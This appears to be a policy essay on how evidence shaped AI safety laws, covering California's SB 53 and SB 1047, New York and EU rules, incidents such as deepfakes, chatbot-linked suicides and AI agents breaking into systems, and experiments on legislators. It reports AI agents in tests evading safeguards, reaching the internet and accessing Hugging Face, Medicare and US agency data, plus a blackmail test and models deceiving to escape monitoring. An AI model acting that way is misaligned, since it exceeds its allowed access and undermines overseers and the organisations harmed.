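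Some findings were weak evidence for the bill. The drug-design system would have fallen far below SB 53's computing threshold, so it supports Newsom's complaint about small, specialised models more than it supports a law that covers only the largest. The boat race shows how an AI system can pursue the wrong goal, but on its own it would not persuade a legislator to regulate frontier models.

The experiments supported the bill's disclosure rules much better. Legislators knew about the blackmail test only because Anthropic had chosen to publish it. Another developer could have found the same behaviour and said nothing. Staff also quoted the working group's account of tobacco companies, which had hidden what they knew about smoking and cancer. A legislator could think developers should reveal their test results without believing that AI would cause a catastrophe.

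### What California gave up

Almost all of SB 53's rules are process rules, such as duties to test, document or report, which govern how developers work. SB 1047 had many process rules too, but it also had substantive rules, which govern what developers may build, release or do. The table compares SB 1047, as the committee proposed to amend it in June 2024, with two versions of SB 53. The July 2025 version also includes the committee's amendments.

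| Subject | SB 1047, June 2024 | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties before training | Safeguards, shutdown ability and a safety protocol | None specifically before training | None specifically before training |
| Release of a dangerous model | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed, with published reasons | Allowed, with a published summary of the risk assessment |
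| Shutdown | Developer must be able to do it | Developer must disclose whether it can | No specific rule |
| Independent audit | From 2028 | From 2030 | None |
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs | Developers above 10^26 operations and $100 million in annual revenue | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue |
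| Harm covered | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | The same |
| Reporting deadline | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The same |
| Maximum fine | 10 per cent of development costs, then 30 per cent | $10 million | $1 million |

The final SB 53 kept SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations. Smaller companies that train models above it have to publish only basic information, such as a model's intended uses, but they must also report serious incidents. The largest developers must follow the safety frameworks they publish, but the state does not decide whether those frameworks are good enough.

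The legislature also narrowed the list of incidents that developers must report. The July version of the bill would have required them to report any theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. By September, the bill covered theft only if it resulted in death or bodily injury. The legislature also removed loss of control that damaged only property, and the first time a model crossed one of its developer's own danger thresholds. Developers must still report a model that deceives them to escape monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception happens outside a test and demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

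These changes weakened the part of the bill meant to produce better evidence. A legislature deciding whether to strengthen the law would want to know about near misses, such as the theft of a model that nobody has yet misused. The working group had recommended reporting partly because reporting systems in other industries reveal near misses.

Staff wrote that these and other changes were made "to address opposition concerns". They did not suggest that anyone had found the evidence weaker than in July. In their September letter, the trade associations mostly discussed trade secrets, deadlines, penalties and who should be responsible when another company modifies a model. They also complained that the bill ignored "the very real risks" posed by small companies' models.

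### Which text members voted on

The Senate voted 37–0 for SB 53 in May 2025, when the bill contained only whistleblower protections and the public computing cluster. Wiener added the safety protocols, transparency reports and incident reporting in July, after the working group had finished. The September analysis still gives the 37–0 count, but the vote shows neither unanimous support for regulating catastrophic risk nor how senators judged the laboratory findings.

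The Assembly privacy committee's 10–0 vote in July is more informative because members had already received the list of experiments, and the amendments they were considering included the audits. The final text did not include the audits, and the Senate approved it 29–8 in September.

The Senate passed SB 1047 by 32–1 in May 2024, before the Assembly committee made audits compulsory and clarified the release ban. In late August, legislators voted on a text that the Assembly had softened, yet more senators opposed it than in May. They may have been responding to the campaign against the bill, since the text had become easier for developers to accept.

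### New York and the European Union

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Like SB 53, it required large developers to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents. But it gave them 72 hours to report and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The bill also barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, the rule Wiener had dropped after the veto.

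Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. The amendments removed the release ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, but kept the 72-hour deadline. New York's legislature, like California's in 2024, had been willing to impose stricter duties than its governor would accept.

The European Union went further with less laboratory evidence. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021 to regulate uses of AI, such as hiring or policing, with no special duties for the largest general-purpose models. The accompanying impact assessment therefore did not examine such duties. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and legislators added duties for these models during negotiations that ended in December 2023.

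The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of these models must test them, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. They must also assess and reduce the risks, whereas California mainly requires developers to explain how they approach them. The European Commission can demand changes to a model or have it withdrawn from the market. The act set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could fine companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide revenue.

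EU laws open with recitals, explanatory paragraphs that are their closest equivalent to legislative findings. The AI Act's recitals list major accidents, easier access to weapons and models that copy themselves as possible risks, but they cite no incident or experiment. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for general-purpose AI models in late 2023, more out of concern for the competitiveness of European companies such as Mistral than over proof of harm. EU legislators were adding these rules to a much larger law that most of them already wanted, so it is hard to tell whether a separate bill on catastrophic risk would have passed.

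### Why SB 53 became law

California's legislature had already passed SB 1047 on much weaker evidence, so better evidence cannot explain why it passed SB 53. The Senate's final votes on the two bills were similar, but Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53.

The evidence plausibly persuaded Newsom. He had asked for empirical work, and his own advisers had produced it and reported that the signs of danger were growing. SB 53's findings adopted their language about "growing evidence" of catastrophic risks. Wiener had also followed many of their recommendations, so Newsom would have found it awkward to call the new bill unscientific.

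But SB 53 did not fix the problem that Newsom had explained most clearly in 2024. It still selected models by computing power, and it added a revenue threshold that excused smaller companies from most of its duties. The California Chamber of Commerce and two other trade associations pointed this out, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with a powerful model. They quoted the working group, which had cautioned against thresholds based on company size. If Newsom had meant his objection as a strict condition, he should have vetoed SB 53 as well.

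The duties changed more than the evidence did between SB 1047 and SB 53. For a model that cost $100 million to develop, the June version of SB 1047 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. Anthropic supported SB 53 because it would formalise what it and several competitors already did, and contrasted the bill with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous year. Amendments also removed SB 53's audit requirement between July and September but left the list of experiments unchanged. This is good evidence that opponents were bargaining over the burden on developers, though nobody can know whether Newsom would have vetoed a bill with audits.

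Politics had also changed since 2024, when Newsom could point to safety work by federal agencies and Lofgren could argue that Congress should lead. President Trump revoked President Biden's main AI order in January 2025, and Congress passed no safety law for frontier models that year. In July the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove a provision that would have discouraged states from regulating AI. Newsom had written in his veto message that California might need to act alone if Congress did not act, and by September 2025 it was easier to argue that Congress would not.

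Two bills before one governor are too few to separate these causes completely. Lighter duties seem the most important, especially because New York's governor also insisted on them. The new evidence probably helped mainly by giving Newsom a respectable reason to accept a bill he could already tolerate. Wiener did not include a ban on releasing dangerous models in SB 53, so it is unknown whether the laboratory findings would have been enough to save one.

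## Recorded incidents involving AI systems

Legislators have had to judge real incidents as well as the laboratory tests behind SB 53, which showed what AI models could do in invented situations. Some incidents had identifiable victims, such as schoolgirls whose classmates made fake nude pictures of them, and teenagers who killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. In others, which AI companies disclosed in 2026, AI agents broke into other organisations' computer systems but did little direct damage.

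### Fake nudes of schoolgirls

In October 2023 a student in Aledo, Texas, used an AI app to turn ordinary photographs of 14-year-old Elliston Berry and several of her friends into fake nudes, which spread on Snapchat. The same month, girls at Westfield High School in New Jersey, including 14-year-old Francesca Mani, learned that boys had made similar pictures of them. Both girls campaigned for a federal law, and Berry told her story at a hearing that Senator Ted Cruz held in Texas in June 2024.

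Berry's family had asked Snapchat for almost nine months to remove the pictures, and the company did so only after Cruz's office intervened. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced that June, addressed both the pictures and the delay in removing them. It criminalized publishing intimate images of someone without consent, including images made with AI, and required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's request.

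There was never any doubt that sexual deepfakes caused harm, unlike social media's disputed link to depression, because the pictures existed and the girls could recognise themselves in them. It was less clear how common the problem was. In a 2024 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, 15 per cent of high-school students said they knew of a sexual deepfake of someone connected to their school. That figure measures awareness rather than the number of deepfakes, because hundreds of students may know about one picture.

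The Senate passed the act without objection in February 2025, the House passed it by 409 votes to 2, and President Trump signed it in May, 19 months after the incidents. Thomas Massie, who voted against it, called it "ripe for abuse", and free-speech groups feared that people would use the 48-hour rule to suppress lawful posts. These critics did not dispute what had happened to the girls. Meta, Snap and TikTok supported the act.

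Bills with sympathetic victims did not always become law. In July 2024 the Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would have let victims of sexually explicit deepfakes sue the people who made the images, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended.

### Deaths after conversations with chatbots

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October, and a federal judge in the case later declined to accept that a chatbot's output is speech. California State Senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243 in January 2025, and Garcia testified for it in Sacramento. Her son's death occurred outside California, although the company is based there.

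California lawmakers had a local case to cite only at the end of the legislative process. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Orange County, killed himself in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI in late August, about two weeks before the final votes. The state Senate had already passed the bill once by then, so Raine's death cannot explain why the bill existed, though it may have made the bill harder to oppose.

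Both families had transcripts, which are unusually direct evidence. Adam's father told a US Senate subcommittee that ChatGPT had mentioned suicide 1,275 times in their conversations, six times as often as his son had. OpenAI answered in court that the chatbot had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had had suicidal thoughts before he used it. Both accounts could be accurate, and the transcript doesn't show what Adam would have done without the chatbot.

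OpenAI later reported that an estimated 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million users, that is about 1.2 million people a week. Many of them would have been suicidal anyway, so the figure cannot show whether the chatbot helped or harmed them on balance.

SB 243 passed the Assembly 59–1 and the Senate 33–3, and Governor Newsom signed it in October 2025, about 20 months after Setzer's death. It requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for dealing with suicidal users and to remind children every three hours that they are talking to a machine. It also lets people sue if a violation injures them. Newsom had much the same evidence for AB 1064, a stricter bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, but he vetoed it the same day. That bill would have kept children from using companion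 chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or pose certain other dangers. Newsom thought it might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" for minors.

New Jersey's A5607 goes further than SB 243. It would treat all chatbots as consumer products, including those for customer service and office work (Giella, 2026, *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*). A company could be liable for an injury even if it had taken all reasonable care, so a family would not have to prove negligence. They would presumably still have to show that the chatbot caused the injury, which is the hardest part of a case like Raine's.

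The testimony for A5607 was broader than Garcia's but less specific. The privacy group EPIC, which helped write the model bill on which A5607 is based, listed suicide, violence, financial scams, unhealthy attachment and "AI psychosis" among the harms, and said a third of adults had used chatbots. The passages Giella quotes include no named victim from New Jersey. An Assembly committee approved the bill 5–1, with one abstention, on 19 October 2026, two weeks after it was introduced. In mid-November it was pending in the Appropriations Committee.

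### Break-ins with little direct damage

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had got round their safeguards, reached the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then reported three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. According to Seewald (2026), in *Macurdy AI bills draw warnings about costs, rapidly advancing AI models*, Anthropic blamed a configuration error that had left the tests connected to the internet. By late September reporters had also reported that OpenAI's agents had accessed data at the US Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

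The best-documented case is Australian. An OpenAI agent that had been researching medical spending entered a statistics portal run by Medicare, the public health insurance system, and retrieved some data that was not public. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or other personal information. Emails that a minister released to parliament in November show how slowly the news travelled, as Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out:

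| Date (2026) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---:|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address meant for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff at the agency that runs Medicare notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
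| 19 September | The prime minister's office has been told by this date | 92 |

OpenAI had therefore known for at least 29 days before it told anyone in Australia. The government then took another nine days to tell Prime Minister Anthony Albanese. He complained that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee on 6 October. He said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and had contacted technical people (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*).

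The breach is weak evidence that AI agents injure people, but much better evidence that a leading company can take weeks to notice what its agents have done and weeks more to tell the victim. California's 2002 payroll break-in was useful to legislators because it showed similar delays in detection and notification.

Lawmakers also had to rely largely on the companies to learn of these events. OpenAI found the Medicare breach while reviewing billions of past test and training runs. A company that did no such review would have reported fewer incidents, so the number of known incidents depends partly on how hard each developer looked.

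### Liability and competition with China

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders in September that the incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage agents could do to computer systems. They wanted a vote on the bill they had introduced a year earlier for a federal programme to test advanced AI. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes other proposals that gained new attention, including one by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran that would require AI systems to have a human-operated "kill switch".

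OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face case in July, but Solender dates several of the new bipartisan efforts to the week in September after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned that AI might destroy humanity. This timing suggests that the warnings drew politicians' attention at least as much as the break-ins did, though each probably made the other more credible.

On 30 September Hawley chaired a Senate subcommittee hearing on attacks by AI agents. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Hawley was unsure whether AI would lead to human extinction but was deeply concerned about the cyberattacks. The attacks had given him a reason to regulate that did not depend on predicting extinction. He argued that AI is a product and that its makers should pay if they build it recklessly. His examples, a hospital emergency room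 that crashes and a bank whose customers cannot get their money, were hypothetical.

Hawley called five witnesses:

- **Daniel Kokotajlo**, a former OpenAI employee who runs the AI Futures Project, said that about 1,000 agents had attacked Hugging Face and predicted groups hundreds of times larger. He wanted developers to give outsiders their incident logs.
- **Marius Hobbhahn** of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, asked Congress to require that independent researchers get the same access as a developer's own employees.
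- **Paul Ohm**, a law professor at Georgetown, warned that hacking laws often require proof of intent, which is hard to apply to software. He proposed strict liability for serious injuries and deaths, so that victims would not have to prove carelessness.
- **Chris Painter** of the evaluator METR and **Kurt Gaudette** of the cybersecurity company Dragos also testified.

Most of the other Republicans were more worried about China. Rick Scott of Florida said repeatedly that the Chinese Communist Party wanted to destroy the American way of life, and Joni Ernst of Iowa acknowledged people's fears but said the country must keep innovating. Ashley Moody of Florida asked about fraud, harm to children and the reporting of incidents. Democrats favoured mandatory safety standards, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). In that account nobody denied that the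 break-ins had happened. The senators disagreed about whether regulation would make the United States lose its lead, and incident reports could not settle that question.

The day after the hearing, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy had a bill to make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan proposed making it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). On the day Trahan announced her proposal, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for catastrophic risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

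Senators Brian Schatz, Mark Warner and Andy Kim tried to force a vote on another bill, which would create an AI safety board and make developers share new models with the government before release. In an interview for *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue* (Grube, 2026), Schatz said he wanted rules in place before something "horrifying" happened. But House Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled that the House would not act before a recess lasting until after the November elections, and President Trump had called fears of an AI takeover a hoax. The White House instead obtained a voluntary commitment from AI executives, which Trump called "morally binding".

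### New York asks for a number

The New York City Council advertised its 5 October hearing as the first time that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta would testify publicly under oath since the recent incident reports. Former employees also spoke, including Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic weeks earlier. He told council members he thought humanity would "more likely than not" lose control of AI, and that this could lead to extinction.

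Speaker Julie Menin then asked the companies to quantify the risk of the worst catastrophe. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said she did not know and did not think it mattered whether the chance was 1, 10 or 20 per cent, because none of those would be acceptable. Menin called the answer "flippant at best", according to ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). Dwyer's reply was ethically defensible, but it did not help the Council decide how much regulation the risk justified. Coxon had offered a probability, but councillors had no way to check it.

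EPIC notes that none of the companies' representatives could confirm that their company had liability insurance for a catastrophe. Asking about insurance was useful because an insurer has to put a price on a risk even when the insured company will not. EPIC also urged the Council to address harms already affecting New Yorkers.

The Council was considering about ten bills, including proposals to make companies disclose information about AI tools, require third parties to approve AI systems used in the city, and give whistleblowers a share of fines. Menin insisted that the city was not trying to stifle innovation (Gioino (2026), in *New York City writes bill to rein in AI*).

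In written testimony, Tomkowitz (2026), of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, objected that definitions of terms such as "AI model" and "chatbot" were so broad that they could cover routine business software. He said the third-party rule could work as an approval system for low-risk products, and that some bills would make companies comply with standards nobody had written yet. He also asked whether the city needed its own rules now that New York State had the RAISE Act. But he supported emergency planning and protection for employees who report public safety concerns in good faith. He also accepted the aim of making incidents more transparent, provided companies had time to check the facts.

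The complaint that the bills were too broad is partly justified, because they did not match the incidents closely. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. A rule about AI systems sold in New York would probably not have applied to it, but would have applied to many products that had never broken into a computer system. The request for more time is less persuasive because OpenAI took at least 29 days to send an email in one case.

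### State legislators and the gap in SB 53

Two weeks later, on the day that a New Jersey committee approved the chatbot bill, Assemblyman Andrew Macurdy presented three other AI bills at a hearing in the same chamber. One would require some developers to make disclosures to the state's attorney general. Macurdy had introduced the bills in May, before any of the break-ins were public, and cited the OpenAI and Anthropic cases in support at the hearing. He said "it doesn't take much imagination" to foresee worse. A business association answered that separate state rules would be costly for small companies and might keep some products out of New Jersey, Seewald reports. The committee did not vote on Macurdy's bills.

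At an oversight hearing on SB 53 on 27 October, California legislators questioned company executives and experts about the loss of control over AI agents. Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the hearing, said it was unacceptable to release models "into the wild" and then live with the consequences. She promised a comprehensive package of bills as soon as the legislature returned (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*).

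The incidents exposed a gap that California's legislature created in 2025 when it narrowed SB 53's reporting duties. OpenAI probably did not have to tell the state about the Hugging Face case, which happened during a test, or about the Medicare breach, because neither is known to have injured anyone.

The companies' position had changed. According to Leathley, Anthropic wrote to Governor Newsom in October that courts should be able to block AI programs that pose severe risks. California had dropped a proposed ban on releasing dangerous models after Newsom's 2024 veto.

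Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1 (described in her *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act*, 2026) on 7 December, the first day of the new session. The same day, state senators proposed a temporary moratorium on AI that improves itself and a requirement for emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). SB 53 had avoided substantive rules of this sort.

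### Australia's planned regulator

Albanese's government was already preparing AI laws for 2027 when it learned of an OpenAI data breach affecting an Australian government agency. The prime minister already favoured regulation, so the breach reinforced his plans but did not prompt them (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*).

The breach seems to have changed what the laws would contain. Soon after it became public, experts expected the government to require reporting of security breaches caused by AI, similar to an existing 72-hour rule for firms, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). On 10 November the government announced a dedicated AI safety regulator that could impose large penalties on companies that refuse independent checks or do not report incidents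 quickly. It also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered after the breach. One was to create an offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from doing harm, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

The emphasis on rapid notification fits the evidence well, because delay was the clearest problem in the incident. The criminal offence is based more on what might happen in a future incident.

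### Laws and proposals by December 2026

| Measure | Incident behind it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act (Congress) | Fake nudes of schoolgirls | Law since May 2025 |
| SB 243 (California) | Teenagers' suicides | Law since October 2025 |
| A5607 (New Jersey) | Chatbot harms in general | Passed one committee by mid-November |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (Congress) | Break-ins by AI agents | Introduced, not law |
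| New York City bills | Break-ins and insiders' warnings | Heard in October, not law |
| AB 1 and related bills (California) | SB 53 oversight, break-ins | Introduced on 7 December |
| National AI standards (Australia) | Planned earlier, strengthened after Medicare | Legislation due in 2027 |

In mid-October, Governor Hochul had yet to decide on bills about chatbots and data centres that New York's legislature had passed (Gonzalez, 2026, *New York still needs more AI regulation*). None of the bills responding directly to the agents' break-ins had become law.

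It is too early to conclude that near misses lead only to talk. The laws with named victims took 19 and 20 months, and in December the Hugging Face disclosure was less than five months old. Hawley and Murphy produced their bill within three months of the disclosure, while the TAKE IT DOWN Act reached Congress eight months after the Texas and New Jersey incidents. But the proposals that followed the break-ins ask more of developers than SB 243 does, and they have stronger opponents than the TAKE IT DOWN Act had.

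### Near misses as warnings or reassurance

Psychologists have found that near misses often reassure people. In experiments published in 2008, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked people to judge the manager of an unmanned space mission. Some read that the mission had succeeded, some that it had failed, and others that it had avoided disaster only by luck. The manager made the same decisions in all three versions, yet people rated the lucky manager nearly as highly as the successful one and well above the one who failed.

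Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen described a similar result in 2011. Students had to decide whether to drive a Mars rover through a forecast sandstorm that had a 40 per cent chance of wrecking its wheels. Of those told that earlier rovers had come through such storms unharmed, about three-quarters drove on, compared with 13 per cent of the others. The past escapes made the same stated odds feel less dangerous.

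People's response to an event depends as much on how it is described as on its outcome. Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found in 2012 that people who heard about a hurricane that had spared a house became less willing to protect themselves from the next one. The effect reversed when the story stressed how close the storm had come to doing harm. Madsen and his colleagues found a similar pattern outside the laboratory in 2016. American airlines learned from near misses that were obviously dangerous, but not from those that seemed benign.

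None of these studies tested legislators, who also have voters and donors to consider. Still, Australian ministers presented the Medicare breach both as a warning and as a reassurance at the same press conference. Albanese said its direct implications were minor, but that a similar incident elsewhere might be more serious. His deputy, Richard Marles, said the review had found "really good cybersecurity protections" and that Australians should feel enormously confident.

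## Experiments and surveys on how legislators use evidence

Legislative records rarely show whether a piece of evidence changed anyone's mind. Between Governor Newsom's veto and his signing of SB 53, the laboratory findings, the duties in the bill and national politics all changed, so nobody can isolate the effect of any one of them on his decision. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly choosing which officials receive a story, a study or a briefing. If the groups then behave differently by more than chance would explain, the evidence is the likely cause.

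### Stories and expert information about AI

In late 2021 the political scientists Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, working with a think tank, emailed all roughly 7,300 US state legislators. Each legislator received one of six messages at random, with an invitation to a webinar about AI. Some messages contained a story, for example about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error, or about growing competition with China. Others gave neutral expert information with a fact sheet. A control message only introduced the think tank.

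*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) reports that stories raised legislators' engagement by 30 per cent over the control message, and that expert information did about as well. Legislators counted as engaged if they clicked on the story or fact sheet, or registered for or attended a webinar. The increase is relative, so if 10 in every 100 legislators had responded to the control message, 13 would have responded to a story. Among both Democrats and Republicans, messages about social and ethical effects did as well as messages about economics and geopolitics.

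So a story was no better than facts at getting a legislator's attention. But the experiment did not directly compare a victim's story with a statistic, because a story about competition with China has no victim.

A click is also weak evidence of persuasion, because the person clicking may be an aide, or an opponent looking for something to criticise. In *All a-board* (2023), researchers emailed 4,320 school district leaders about a website for redrawing school attendance boundaries. Few clicked, and emails that mentioned "attendance boundaries" tended to get fewer clicks, perhaps because the subject is unpopular. Click rates may therefore partly reflect whether an email's wording puts people off.

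In a more recent experiment on the general public, *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) compared a factual climate report with letters that an AI system wrote in the voice of a person or child from the future. Among 1,654 people, the letters changed support for climate policy by no more than 0.05 points on a seven-point scale, and the margins of error rule out an advantage of more than about 0.2 points. Legislators might react differently, but the result gives campaigners little reason to replace a good report with letters like these.

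### Briefings that changed support for bills

Zelizer (2018), in *Legislating while Learning*, measured something closer to lawmaking. The experiment involved a staff member of the veterans' caucus in an unnamed state legislature, a group of members interested in veterans' affairs. The staff member briefed 76 of the 99 members of the lower house, nearly all in person, on four bills each, chosen at random from a list of 16. One of the bills would have stopped military training courses from counting towards a limit on state scholarships. Its one-page briefing set out the current law, the problem and the likely cost, at least $200,000 a year.

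In Zelizer's study, legislators cosponsored 13.5 per cent of the bills they were briefed on and 8.1 per cent of the others. Cosponsoring means publicly adding one's name to a bill, which takes more commitment than a click. The effect was about the same for bills that reached the floor, where every member would have heard of them, which suggests that the briefings did more than remind members that the bills existed.

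One of the 16 bills contained a drafting error serious enough to provoke opposition from powerful lobbyists, and the sponsor corrected it only after the briefings. Of the 21 members briefed on that bill, 16 voted for it, compared with 51 of the 55 who were not. The 17-percentage-point gap suggests that information can change votes as well as attention, but it amounts to three or four votes on one bill, which Zelizer singled out after the fact.

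Stronger evidence about votes comes from a New Mexico experiment with public opinion data. In 2008 researchers asked 10,690 residents about the governor's spending proposals, then gave a randomly chosen half of the legislature the results from their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wanted. Opinion polls like the one behind California's drone bill SB 142 may therefore be effective at winning votes.

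The veterans' bills were an easy test for briefings. None of the 579 lobbyists registered in the state represented veterans, members had few staff, and hardly anyone wants to be seen opposing help for former soldiers. Members briefed on a frontier AI bill, by contrast, will probably also hear from several companies that dispute it. Even so, ten of the 16 veterans' bills never reached a floor vote, and Zelizer attributes most of the failures to cost. California's suspense file stops bills in much the same way.

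### The same facts from a lobbyist

A follow-up experiment in 2016 tested whether it mattered who briefed the legislators. The caucus staff member briefed some legislators in the same chamber, while a citizen advocate gave others the same information. The advocate was a disabled veteran and former legislative intern who knew many of the members and had interviewed some of them on his own television show. He met 22 of the 24 legislators on his list.

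Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) found in *The Limits of Lobbying* that the staff member raised support for the bills by about 4 percentage points and that the advocate had no detectable effect. The raw difference for the staff member was more than 10 points, but part of it came from a chance imbalance in the mix of bills. In three further experiments, lobbyists for colleges emailed information to about 200 legislators in a northern state and asked them to tweet their support for student aid or building grants. The information made no measurable difference, and in the last experiment nobody in either group tweeted. Tweets are a poor measure of lobbying because much of it is meant to stay private.

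These results seem to clash with the legislative records, in which police, marketers and technology companies repeatedly won changes to bills. But the advocate could only explain why a bill was a good idea, while those groups could also oppose a bill publicly, and often agreed to stop if its author removed the part they disliked.

The results fit better with senators' trust in Facebook's internal research, because Facebook, unlike an advocate, has no obvious reason to make the case for a bill sound strong. If other legislatures are similar, the findings behind SB 53 reached members through one of the best available channels, an analysis by their own committee's staff. The same list of experiments might have had less influence in a letter from a group campaigning for the bill.

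### Large studies and local ones

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, tested how much officials care about a study's size and location. They asked 764 Brazilian municipal officials, mostly mayors, to estimate how much an early-childhood programme would raise test scores in their own municipality. Each official could then pay to learn the result of a study from Jamaica, Colombia, Michigan or the United States as a whole, knowing only its location and how many children it covered.

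The officials bid with tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States. On average they offered 45 of their 100 tickets, worth about $36. Those who saw a result moved their estimates about a third of the way towards it. For example, an official who had expected an effect of 0.4 standard deviations and read about a study that found 0.7 would typically end up at about 0.5. More than a quarter did not change their estimates, though some may have made changes too small to record, because the survey accepted answers only in steps of 0.1.

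The officials gave the larger studies, which had more than 1,400 children, about one and a half times the weight of the smaller ones, which had 130 or fewer. Statistical theory would justify a bigger difference. They gave no extra weight to results from Jamaica and Colombia, although both countries are closer to Brazil in income than the United States is.

Hjort and colleagues had no comparable Brazilian study to offer, so it would be wrong to infer that legislators don't care about local evidence. Research on American officials is mixed. Nozomi Nakajima found that education officials preferred studies from places like their own. *City Learning*, a survey of mayors, found that mayors sometimes pass over nearby or similar cities to learn from "high capacity" ones they respect. Similarly, other states copied California's breach-notification law whether or not they resembled California.

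None of these studies tested whether an injury in another state is as persuasive as one at home. They concerned policies, and an official can copy a preschool programme from Michigan but still think a death in Michigan is for that state to deal with. The best evidence on this question is still historical, such as the ChoicePoint letters.

The second Brazilian experiment tracked whether officials acted on the research they were shown. The researchers randomly invited 881 of the 1,818 mayors at a convention to a 45-minute session about research on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. About 38 per cent of those invited came. Between 15 and 24 months later, 32 per cent of municipalities in the control group were using reminders, and attending the session had raised the probability of using them by 10 percentage points. Because most invited mayors did not attend, the average effect of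 being invited was only about 4 points.

This is the clearest case here of research changing what a government did. But the letters were cheap, brought in money and had no organised opponents, which made them a much easier test than a rule that forces a powerful industry to spend money. A Brazilian mayor also has far more power to act alone than a legislator does, and some mayors may have been responding to the suggestion rather than the research behind it.

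### Evidence that politicians would rather not believe

A survey of Danish city councillors showed how badly politicians can read evidence that conflicts with their views. Researchers invited all 2,445 councillors to take part in November 2014, and 39 per cent responded. Some saw invented figures for parents' satisfaction with two schools and had to say which school did better. Only one answer was correct, because 84 per cent of parents were satisfied with one school and 75 per cent with the other, but the councillors had to work out these percentages themselves.

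When the schools were called A and B, about three-quarters of the councillors answered correctly. The researchers then labelled one school public and the other private, a divisive distinction in Danish politics. In this experiment and a similar one about road maintenance, 84 to 98 per cent of the councillors whose views best matched the figures read them correctly, compared with 38 to 61 per cent of those whose views conflicted most with the figures. Ordinary citizens showed a similar bias.

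More evidence did not help in another version of the experiment, where councillors saw one, three or five sets of figures, all pointing the same way. When the figures showed the private provider doing better, the gap between the two camps was 28 percentage points with one set and 50 with five, mainly because councillors who liked the result became better at reading the figures while the others hardly improved. In a later Danish experiment, politicians who had to justify their answers relied even more on their prior attitudes, which is worrying because justifying positions is a large part of a legislator's job.

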